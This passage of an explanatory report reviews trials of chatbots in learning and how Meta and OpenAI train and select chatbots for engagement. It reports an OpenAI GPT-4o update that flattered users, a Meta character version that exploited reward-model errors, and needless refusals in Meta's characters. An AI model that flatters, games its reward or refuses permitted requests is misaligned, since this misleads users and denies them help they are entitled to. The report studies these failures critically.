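The Baylor result points the other way, so the fairest reading is that better teaching sometimes gets lower ratings than worse teaching, sometimes higher, and often about the same. Ratings also depend on what students are asked to rate. In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, students who had read the passage repeatedly were the most confident but found it the least interesting, rating it 3.8 out of 7, against 4.6 for those who had taken three tests.

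There is also some evidence that student feedback changes how instructors teach. Deslauriers and colleagues cite research showing that a third of instructors who try active teaching go back to lecturing, many of them because students complained. Judging teaching by performance in class instead would not necessarily help. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Science of Learning and the Learning of Science* notes that people often choose teaching methods based on performance during instruction, although practice that goes smoothly can leave people retaining less later.

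The argument is mostly conjecture when it comes to return visits. The students in these experiments were fulfilling course requirements or attending classes they had enrolled in, so nobody measured whether they would have come back by choice. Deslauriers and colleagues cite other research in which active teaching increased attendance, the opposite of what the argument implies. However, attendance at a university course may be a poor guide to use of a free app, because a frustrated user can quit the app without putting a degree at risk.

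Initial dislike can also fade. In a later physics course, an instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining why effort can feel like failure. By the end of the semester, more than 65% of students said they felt significantly better about the effectiveness of active learning, although no comparison group went without the talk. *Test Experience, Direct Instruction, and Their Combination Promote Accurate Beliefs* describes a similar approach, in which people practise both methods and find out which worked better for them. A two-week A/B test of a tutor, like one of a feed change, would record the early frustration and miss any later change of mind.

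## Do people understand more after learning with a chatbot?

A student learning about bonds can ask a chatbot to explain why their prices fall or to do her homework. Her homework will probably improve either way, so only a test she takes without help, ideally some time later, would show whether she understands more.

Trials with such tests have found effects ranging from clear harm to clear benefit. Much of the difference seems to depend on how the chatbot affected the learner's effort. Some chatbots did the work for learners, some prompted learners to think for themselves, and others removed obstacles so that learners could put more effort into the material.

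### The same model with and without hints

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of practising mathematics. One group used a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, another used the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints without revealing the answer, and the rest practised without AI. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part, over four 90-minute sessions.

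Pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% lower on an exam they took alone. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems than those without AI and did about as well on the exam.

*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) warns against treating the second result as a gain in learning. The hints removed most of the harm, but pupils who received them learned no more than they would have from practising alone. Practice scores would therefore have misled a school choosing between the two chatbots and no chatbot, because the highest scores came with no improvement on the exam.

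### When the chatbot does the work

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger loss among adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half had a GPT-4o assistant that could solve both tasks correctly. Immediately afterwards, everyone took a quiz without AI.

The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to InfoQ, a software news site. Shen and Tamkin put the gap at 0.74 standard deviations, so the average programmer with AI scored about as well as someone at the 23rd percentile of the other group. The gap was widest on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which probably taught them how to debug. The assistant saved only about two minutes on average, a difference that could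 easily be due to chance.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the programmers by how they had used the assistant.

| What programmers did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
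| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and programmers who were keener to learn may have both asked more questions and scored higher. Apart from two individuals, people who followed the three better patterns scored only about as well as those who had no assistant. The instructions also encouraged delegation by asking everyone to finish as fast as possible for a flat fee.

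*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes similar experiments, including one in which people solved fraction problems with either ChatGPT or a panel of tips. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, reports that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations across 1,222 participants. The loss was concentrated among people who asked for solutions instead of hints. Those who had used AI also gave up more readily when working alone, so they may have become less willing to struggle as well as missed some practice.

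Delegation sometimes improves the work without affecting learning much. The same review describes a trial with 117 people in which ChatGPT improved essays but had no detectable effect on learning. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that students on a mathematical proof course earned higher homework marks when they had earlier access to AI tools, but did no better or worse on the next exam, which they took without AI. Later in the course, students who used the chatbot more had lower exam scores. They also tended to have less confidence in their ability, so the chatbot may not have caused the lower scores.

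In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, people who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Participants chose whether to ask for help, so the help may not have caused the difference.

Evidence from ordinary use is consistent with this. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) analysed millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform over almost three years after ChatGPT appeared. It compared problems that were more and less susceptible to AI use, with and without supervision, and concluded that AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and how much they learned from them.

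A chatbot can also replace the work of searching. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* points out that a web search makes people choose keywords, open pages and compare sources. This takes longer but gives them practice in judging what they read. In a study described in *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, people who researched a question with ChatGPT reported less mental load than those who used a search engine, but they explored the question in less depth.

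### When students decide how to use it

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested an ordinary chatbot and got a more encouraging result. In spring 2025, they gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool and had a GPT-4o account open. The others could use only traditional resources, such as Wikipedia. Correct answers on the tests earned lottery tickets, so students had a reason to learn the subject as well as finish the essay.

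Students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, but they also broke the test rules more often. Excluding the rule-breakers reduces the gain to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on whether they are identified by proctors' observations, students' own reports, or both. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the lead was 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations), just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.068).

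Both groups studied for about the same length of time. Students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching, and they most often asked the chatbot to explain a concept. The chatbot seems to have helped these students get past obstacles more than it did their thinking for them.

The chat logs support this interpretation. About 61% of the students who used AI worked with it, mostly to get explanations, while 9% had it do the work for them and most of the rest did both. Those who got explanations scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on the test a week later than students who had no AI, and those who delegated scored 0.24 lower. The delegators' original essays were 1.5 standard deviations better than those of the students without AI, but this advantage was gone when they wrote a new essay unaided. However, the delegators probably numbered fewer than ten, so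 these estimates are very uncertain.

Shen and Tamkin found harm with the same model and the same time limit, which is puzzling. The Middlebury students had to show what they knew about a subject, and a good explanation could supply much of that knowledge. The programmers had to find faults in code, which is harder to learn from an explanation, and they were also in a hurry. Either difference could explain the different results, but neither experiment tested whether it does.

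### Tutors that ask for effort

A teacher can design a chatbot that makes students do some of the work, rather than leaving that choice to them. Kestin, Miller and colleagues tested such a tutor with 194 Harvard physics students in autumn 2023 (*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, 2024). Each student learned one topic with the tutor and another in an active-learning class. KQED reported that the researchers instructed the tutor to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, and that Kestin gave it the feedback notes he planned to use in class.

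Students in Kestin's trial learned more with the tutor than in an active class, and in less time. This is a demanding comparison, because active classes had outperformed lectures in the earlier Harvard experiment. Students in that experiment still preferred lectures, whereas Kestin's students felt more motivated with the tutor than in class. Effort may be less unpleasant when students can work at their own pace and get an immediate reply. But the trial covered only two lessons and measured only immediate gains, so it can't show whether the advantage lasted.

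Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave learners the same AI tool but randomly steered some of them away from simply taking answers. In four, steering raised later unaided scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. The methods were teacher-designed hints (in the Turkish trial), written advice, a structured series of prompts, and required note-taking.

Steering did not always work. Programming students in Munich learned no more from a tutor that guided them step by step than from ordinary ChatGPT. In Nottingham, written advice made students learning Esperanto less likely to paste questions into ChatGPT but did not improve their exam scores. Making students wait for help adds friction but does not necessarily make them think harder. In a trial in Berlin, which was not one of the six, students who could use an AI tutor throughout a session gained 0.34 standard deviations over those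 with only a textbook. For students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor, the advantage was only 0.13 and was not statistically significant.

### Larger trials and comparisons with people

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of Google's Gemini chatbot, in half of their weekly lessons, while the other classes continued as usual. On an unaided test at the end, pupils in the Gemini classes scored 0.258 standard deviations higher (p = 0.029), enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, dropout was unrelated to which group pupils were in.

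Google's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* describes the gain as 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. If Google calculated this from the 0.258 figure, pupils there normally gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year, so the number of years is large partly because ordinary progress is slow. Google also says that pupils were building conceptual understanding in over 90% of conversations, but this is its own assessment of its product. The trial had no group using an ordinary chatbot, so it can't show how much the guidance contributed.

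In Nigeria, a trial with 759 secondary pupils found similar gains from practising English with a chatbot in teacher-guided sessions. Contractor and Reyes report gains of 0.24 standard deviations on an English test and 0.21 on the school's regular exam. A chatbot may help most where pupils otherwise get little individual attention, and a teacher in the room can keep them working. Those conditions could explain why these trials found gains and the one in Turkey did not, although the trials also differed in length, subject and model.

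Other researchers have compared chatbots with human tutors. Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Only ChatGPT's hints produced a significantly larger gain than no hints, but the two kinds of hint did not differ significantly. *StudentBench* (2026) tested live tutoring for the GRE, an American admissions exam for postgraduate study, and found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors. The tutors could see a student's mistakes on the first test but not the questions on the second, so they could not coach students in the answers.

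A human tutor can also supervise the chatbot. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. Pupils received either pre-written hints or live chat tutoring, from a human tutor alone or from Google's LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The paper's conclusion about AI tutoring was favourable, but the trial was exploratory and too small to rule out modest differences between human tutoring and supervised AI tutoring.

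### What remains a week later?

As with rereading, an early advantage may not last, so Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) tested people twice in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*. "Engagement" in the title means back-and-forth conversation, not measured use. Between October 2024 and February 2025, the researchers showed people in the United States, India and Singapore real photographs with misleading captions. The main analysis included about 2,200 people.

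One group discussed the claims with a chatbot running on Meta's Llama 3.1. It led them through five steps, such as comparing the picture with the caption and checking the source, and asked a question at each step before giving a verdict. Other groups received a written explanation, links to sources, or unrelated news.

Immediately afterwards, the chatbot group was better than the unrelated-news group at judging which claims were true, by 0.097 standard deviations. This was the largest gain and the only significant one. The format made little difference to people's willingness to share false claims, which a list of links reduced about as much as a conversation did.

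A week later, with no help, the chatbot group had lost its advantage. Its score had fallen by 0.10 points on a five-point scale relative to the unrelated-news group, while the other two groups' scores had moved by less than 0.02. The fall is only marginally significant (p = 0.09, or 0.052 in a simpler test). In one analysis, the original lead had been 0.073 points, so a relative fall of 0.10 would leave the chatbot group roughly level with people who had received no help.

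Jaidka and colleagues see signs of something worse than forgetting, because in India the decline also affected claims that the chatbot had never discussed. This evidence is weak because the decline in Singapore appeared only on claims people had already seen, the United States showed no consistent decline, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The lack of any lasting benefit is better supported, and it fits an earlier study they cite, in which 67 people spent a month checking news with a persuasive AI system. They became more accurate while they had the system, but four weeks later, without it, they were less accurate than at the start.

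This chatbot asked many questions, so asking questions is evidently not enough. It also told people what to check at every step and then gave the verdict, so nobody had to remember the procedure or decide when to use it. Only 76 of the 6,280 logged conversations contained a substantive reply to the chatbot's closing summary, and most of those replies simply accepted the verdict. By contrast, the Middlebury students had written an essay, and they kept most of their gains over the week.

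### How the results compare

The table lists the main trials. The results are differences from the comparison group, in standard deviations.

| Trial | Learners | System | Compared with | Unaided result | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Nearly 1,000 Turkish pupils | GPT-4, 2023 | Practice without AI | −0.19 | After the practice period |
| The same | The same | GPT-4 with hints, 2023 | Practice without AI | −0.01 | After the practice period |
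| Kestin and colleagues | 194 Harvard students | Custom tutor, 2023 | Active class | Higher | Immediately |
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers | GPT-4o, published 2026 | No AI | −0.74 | Immediately |
| Contractor and Reyes | 211 Middlebury students | GPT-4o, 2025 | No AI | +0.28, then +0.21 | Immediately, then a week later |
| Google and Fab AI | 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone | Gemini, 2025 | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 | End of eight weeks |
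| Jaidka and colleagues | About 2,200 adults in three countries | Llama 3.1, 2024–25 | Unrelated news | +0.10, then no advantage | Immediately, then a week later |

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other trials and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They included only randomised trials that compared students with and without AI and tested them unaided. These criteria exclude both Kestin's trial and Shen and Tamkin's.

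Other reviews report larger averages. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* found a gain of 0.53 in theoretical knowledge from personalised learning aids that use language models, but rated the certainty of this evidence as very low. It estimated that the true effect in a new setting could lie anywhere between −0.81 and +1.88. An average is of limited use to a school when results vary so much with how students use the chatbot.

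### Can learners tell whether it worked?

The trials give companies little reason to rely on learners' own judgments of their progress. Knowledge at Wharton reported that students in the Turkish trial who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. At Middlebury, students with AI rated their knowledge no higher than the others did, although they had learned more. Students without AI guessed that it would have raised their scores by 25.5 percentage points, more than six times the effect measured a week later.

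Jaidka and colleagues cite an experiment with 894 people in which those who received political information from a chatbot felt more confident and better informed than those who read the same content as a list, but were worse at recognising misinformation. However, people do not always overestimate what they learn with AI. Shen and Tamkin's programmers correctly reported learning less when they had AI.

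### Is it fair to take the chatbot away?

One objection to every result in the table is that people will have a chatbot at work and at home, so testing them without one may be as pointless as testing an accountant without a calculator. *The calculator analogy* argues that much depended on how teachers used calculators, and that what language models make easy also matters.

A test taken without AI is fair only if it covers things people still need to know when they have AI, and some skills don't meet that standard. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a programmer can fix a syntax mistake with a quick search or a question to an AI. Someone who needs a single piece of code and will never use the library again loses nothing by not learning the library.

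Understanding a subject helps people recognise a chatbot's wrong answers. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) point out in the published version of their paper, *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, that AI makes mistakes and users have to check its output. If a chatbot tells a student that her $1,000 bond is worth $1,009 after interest rates rise, she can tell without calculating that this is wrong, provided she knows that bond prices fall when rates rise. Otherwise, it looks as plausible as the correct answer, $991. Shen and Tamkin similarly argue that human review of AI-written code protects people only if the reviewers can follow the code. Reviewers need to be able to debug, and debugging was the skill that suffered most in Shen and Tamkin's trial.

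More reliable chatbots would weaken this argument, but people would still need enough understanding to realise that there is something to ask. Someone scrolling past a real photograph with a false caption will consult a chatbot only if the caption already seems suspicious.

Researchers could test the objection directly by letting all participants keep the chatbot, planting errors in its answers, and counting how many participants notice. A test taken without the chatbot is a proxy for the ability to spot such errors. It is probably a reasonable proxy if it tests debugging or judging news, but a poor one if it tests memory of syntax.

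### Would newer models change the results?

Most of these trials tested models that are now out of date, such as GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. *StudentBench* is an exception because it added new AI tutors as they became available.

Better models could improve the results that depend on how well a chatbot explains things. Some people in the three-country study complained that the chatbot took two minutes to reply or kept repeating itself, and Jaidka and colleagues accept that a more fluent system might have produced a larger immediate gain. However, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning outcomes between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, perhaps because the tasks rarely needed more than GPT-3.5 could do. That finding may not apply to today's models.

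The harm from delegation depends more on what people do than on how strong the model is. Shen and Tamkin's assistant could already solve both tasks, so a stronger model could not have done much more of the work. A stronger model would, however, let students hand over a wider range of assignments completely. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses from tools that write code without waiting for a question. Some of their participants spent several minutes rereading the instructions and rewording their questions, which may have taught them something.

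## Are chatbots trained and selected for engagement?

A developer's decisions partly determine whether a chatbot explains bond prices to a student or just does her homework. The developer can train a chatbot for engagement by rewarding replies that keep people talking. It can also select for engagement by building several versions and releasing the one people use most. Selection alone can change a product over many releases, even if the developer never trains on usage data.

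### How Meta trains its social characters

Nearly all companies keep these decisions private, but Meta has described them in detail for one product. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, report on 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They define their goal as improving the "breadth and depth" of user engagement. They started from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose language model, and repeated roughly the same cycle for each version after the public launch in July 2024:

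1. Meta logs conversations from the live product, filters them for safety and privacy, and draws a varied sample. No character may supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% must be opening exchanges, because first impressions matter.
2. Trained annotators read these conversations, or chat with the characters themselves, and pick the more engaging of two replies. A preference model, which is a reward model of the kind described earlier, learns to predict their choices.
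3. Other models learn to predict what users will do after a reply, such as sending another message within ten minutes or tapping a thumbs-up.
4. The chatbot writes several candidate replies to each logged message. The software scores them and keeps the best one if its score passes a threshold.
5. Meta fine-tunes the chatbot on the replies it kept, together with other material such as safety examples.
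6. Reinforcement learning then makes replies that the preference model scores highly more likely.
7. Meta compares the new version with the current one in a seven-day A/B test, typically giving each version 10% of the traffic.

The next cycle uses conversations with the new version. In one A/B test, a model trained on messages from conversations with the latest version produced 10.6% more engagement per active user than one trained on older messages.

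The main reward comes from the annotators' preferences. The prediction that a user will write again within ten minutes has a smaller role, helping to choose the example replies in step 4, so Meta does not simply train these characters to maximise the number of messages. But the annotators judge which reply is more engaging, not which is more informative, and the A/B test measures only use.

### Breadth and depth

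Nie and colleagues measure engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test during which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who were active at all. If $n$ users take part in a test with $D$ periods, user $i$ is active in $d_i$ of them, and $S_i$ is that user's total engagement, then

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{d_i}{D} \qquad\qquad \text{depth} = \frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i > 0}$$

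Depth can rise because people leave. Suppose ten people each use a character on one day of the week, and five of them send 20 messages while the other five send four. Depth, counted in messages, is 120/10 = 12. If a new version drives away two of the lighter users and changes nothing for the others, depth rises to 112/8 = 14, although nobody sends more messages. The loss shows up in breadth, which falls by a fifth. Kleinberg and colleagues recommended tracking how many people visit, and how often, for a similar reason.

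Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed between August 2024 and April 2025 increased both measures. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. The table shows the three versions whose figures Nie and colleagues discuss individually, each compared with the version then in use.

| Version | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% |
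| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% |

Breadth and depth usually rose together, which is somewhat reassuring. Going by Kleinberg and colleagues' model, some users would have stopped coming back if the characters had only become harder to put down. But a week may be too short for people to notice that they regret their conversations, and feed users seem to take about three months to adjust to a change in ranking.

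Some of the changes were improvements by almost any standard. Between versions 2 and 8, the share of replies that broke the instructions for a character fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Needless refusals in users' conversations fell from over 20% to under 5% across all the versions. Other changes are harder to judge. Version 10 began sending pictures users hadn't asked for, which contributed to a 2.1% gain in breadth.

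Meta did not measure whether users understood anything better. That is reasonable for characters meant for entertainment and company, which Nie and colleagues contrast with assistants that people expect to be knowledgeable and truthful. They did check that the model could still answer factual questions. On a test of difficult mathematics, Version 7 scored 50.5% and the Llama model it came from scored 68.0%. On a test of general knowledge, they scored 79.5% and 83.6%. These tests measure the chatbot's ability, not the user's, but a company that wanted to teach mathematics would probably not accept the drop in the mathematics score.

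### Why version 12 failed

Before each A/B test, Meta calculates a win rate, which is how often a reward model prefers the new version's reply to the old version's when both answer the same message. Successful versions usually had win rates between 50% and 65%. Version 12's win rate was 70.7% on users' conversations, higher than any successful version's, but only 43.7% on conversations from internal testing. Engagement depth fell when people used it.

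Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited errors in the reward model, so the chatbot's replies scored higher without being more engaging. The replies also contained far more emojis than those of most other versions. Meta has since tried to keep win rates below 65%, and treats a large gap between the two rates as a warning.

This is an example of Goodhart's law in a system designed for engagement. Meta caught the error because it also measured engagement directly, but it had no similar check on understanding. If a future version increased breadth and depth but left users with more false beliefs, none of the measurements in this cycle would detect it.

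Nie and colleagues also found that predictions of user behaviour were too easy to exploit to serve as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. Users often gave a thumbs-up to a concrete answer but not to the clarifying question before it, so the model that predicted thumbs-up favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and pleasantries are common. A tutor trained on such data would receive less reward for asking a student to work something out first, even when this would help the student learn.

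### Choosing an assistant by predicted return visits

Engagement is openly the goal for social characters, but Meta has also used it to compare versions of a general assistant. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for deciding which versions of a conversational assistant to A/B test. Each test takes seven days, and Meta's teams have more candidates than they can test.

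Meta uses predictions of engagement to choose among training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training, and among system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. The predictions rely on a classifier trained on logged conversations to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours of the last one. Each candidate answers 4,832 fixed prompts from past conversations, and the classifier scores its answers. A formula fitted to earlier A/B tests then combines the difference between the candidate's average score and the current version's with three other pieces of information to predict the change in engagement over a week.

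The classifier worked poorly alone. In 113 comparisons from eight later A/B tests, it made 72 definite predictions, of which 24 were right and 31 were in the wrong direction. The full formula made 75, of which 58 were right and none were in the wrong direction; for the other 17, the A/B tests found no clear effect. Much of the improvement came from knowing whether the candidate belonged to a more or less capable class of model than the current version. When both belonged to the same class, as is common when Meta chooses among checkpoints or prompts, Li and colleagues could not show that the formula beat the classifier.

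They write that "the optimization target is not user welfare" and warn that a system tuned towards this target can reward needlessly long interactions. The classifier's target does not distinguish someone who returns because the assistant was useful from someone who returns because it was not. If a student understands the first explanation and leaves, that counts as a failure.

Li and colleagues recommend using the predictions to inform human review, never to decide a launch, which should depend on that review and on A/B tests. This is a sensible precaution, but the A/B tests in their study also measure engagement, so they can correct a bad prediction but can't test whether engagement is the right goal. Meta may well check accuracy and safety separately, but a version that explains things better and brings fewer people back might still never get an A/B test. Li and colleagues acknowledge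 that their method could discard candidates that would have helped users.

### When more questions count as improvement

A company can also use engagement as evidence of success after improving a product for other reasons. In *Sports Agent*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant from the Chinese technology company Alibaba that answers questions about sports results, players and statistics. They trained and revised it mainly by diagnosing its errors. On 500 questions, its factual correctness score, as judged by a language model, rose from 75.8 to 86.3 out of 100, and its average response time fell from 26.4 to 15.5 seconds.

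Chen and colleagues then compared use of the old version in July 2026 with use of the new one in October. Users asked 1.36 times as many questions on average, and the share of sessions with at least three questions was 1.5 times as high. The share of users who returned exactly seven days after their first visit was 2.39 times as high. The researchers call all three increases improvements.

The comparison was not randomised. July fell in the off-season, when many people asked about player transfers, while games had resumed by October. Chen and colleagues accept that the new version does not explain all of the increase. Faster, more accurate answers may have encouraged users to ask more, but people might also have needed more questions to find what they wanted. The researchers also treated answer length as a measure of "richness", and average length rose from about 241 characters to 622. Longer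 answers may explain more or only take longer to read. A short quiz about the answers would help show which, but the study did not include one.

### OpenAI's April 2025 update

The best-documented case involving a widely used general assistant is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later, after users complained that it praised them excessively. When one person jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

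OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, it gave a more technical account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses several reward signals, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

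An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply about the cafe scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.3 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.8 and 0.9. If $w$ is the weight on user ratings, the totals are

$$\text{frank} = 1.0 + 0.3w \qquad\qquad \text{flattering} = 0.8 + 0.9w$$

With a weight of $w = 0.2$, the frank reply scores 1.06 and the flattering reply 0.98, but with $w = 0.5$ they score 1.15 and 1.25. The flattering reply scores higher overall once $w$ exceeds one third, even though the frank reply always scores higher on the main signal. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

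OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new version generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, a small group of users seemed to like the version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive user signals, and later called this "the wrong call".

Thumbs-up ratings measure approval, so by themselves they don't show that OpenAI trained ChatGPT for engagement. But OpenAI says it also examines "usage patterns" in A/B tests, along with ratings and side-by-side preferences. In its account, OpenAI doesn't explain how much those patterns counted in this decision.

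### How much did usage figures matter?

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the newspaper that in early 2023 OpenAI began tracking how often people used the product, which was controversial inside the company. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

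According to four employees, the version OpenAI released in April, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH did too much to keep conversations going and validate the user. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI gave the performance figures more weight than this objection.

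If the employees' account is right, OpenAI selected HH partly for engagement, even though the new training signal measured approval. HH did well on both, so their account doesn't show that OpenAI would have released it if people had returned more often but liked its answers less.

The rollback also had a limited effect. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, and Altman, its chief executive, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI kept the March version to avoid losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

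The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) described a longer history of training on user preferences. OpenAI called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred, millions of times a day, and OpenAI used these choices in training. In passages reproduced in ziyunli's notes on the article, people involved in the training said that early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such choices showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. Some employees had warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

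The effect on use was apparently large. In Mint's reprint of the article, a person who worked on the model described the rise in daily active users as "a 'wow' bump". This is a single anonymous source, and no figure was published. If the account is accurate, training on what people prefer made them use ChatGPT more without making the model noticeably better at science or reasoning. Tests of science and reasoning don't measure clarity or tone, so the training could still have made the model's explanations clearer or its tone more pleasant.

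OpenAI employees had discussed the risk years earlier, when the companion app Replika used OpenAI's language model. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back "presented risks", and that some of the harm was foreseen.

### What happened after the rollback

OpenAI's later decisions are mixed evidence on whether it optimises for engagement. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. A company that cared only about engagement would have little reason to do either. Some users complained that the new model was colder.

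In October, Turley told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to OpenAI's internal messages. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman declared a "code red" at the start of December and called for a surge of work on ChatGPT. In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals", according to Schechner and colleagues. They write that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on these signals and could now benefit from it.

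OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT the following month, despite protests from people attached to it. Fortune (2026) reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose the model each day, perhaps 100,000 people. Because so few people used it, the decision probably reduced engagement very little.

### What the developers say they want

OpenAI says it wants ChatGPT to help people "explore ideas, make decisions, or envision possibilities". After the April update, it promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that it aims for "healthy engagement" and pays attention to whether users return because this shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

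A single flattering reply can win a thumbs-up more easily than a return visit. But defending return visits as a measure relies on revealed preference and has the same weaknesses as the usual defence of feeds. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what users would choose on reflection, but people can be satisfied with teaching from which they learned less, as the students who preferred smooth lectures were.

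These aims all differ from understanding. Someone who asks ChatGPT to draft an email gets what they wanted if the email is good, even if they haven't learned to write one. A general assistant has to serve both that person and the student who wants to understand bonds, so its developer can't reasonably make learning the aim of every conversation.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, three years before OpenAI's troubled update. Some AI experts, they write, were astonished that OpenAI did not already have one. But having such a test doesn't show how a company will weigh the result against usage figures when it chooses a version to release.

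### What can outsiders check?

X has published the weights it uses to rank posts, so anyone can calculate how much a predicted reply adds to a post's score. None of the chatbot developers discussed here has published an equivalent formula with its weights. The table shows where engagement enters each system and what the developer has kept private.

| System | Role of engagement in training | Role of engagement in comparing versions | Kept private |
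|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's social characters | Annotators choose the more engaging reply, and predicted user behaviour helps select examples | Main result of each A/B test | Actual levels of use |
| Meta's assistant | Unknown | Decides which candidates get an A/B test, and is the result the test measures | The formula's coefficients and most of its inputs |
| Alibaba's sports assistant | None reported | Evidence of success after release | Actual levels of use |
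| ChatGPT in April 2025 | Users' ratings, which measure approval | One of several results in A/B tests | Weights of the reward signals, and the A/B results |

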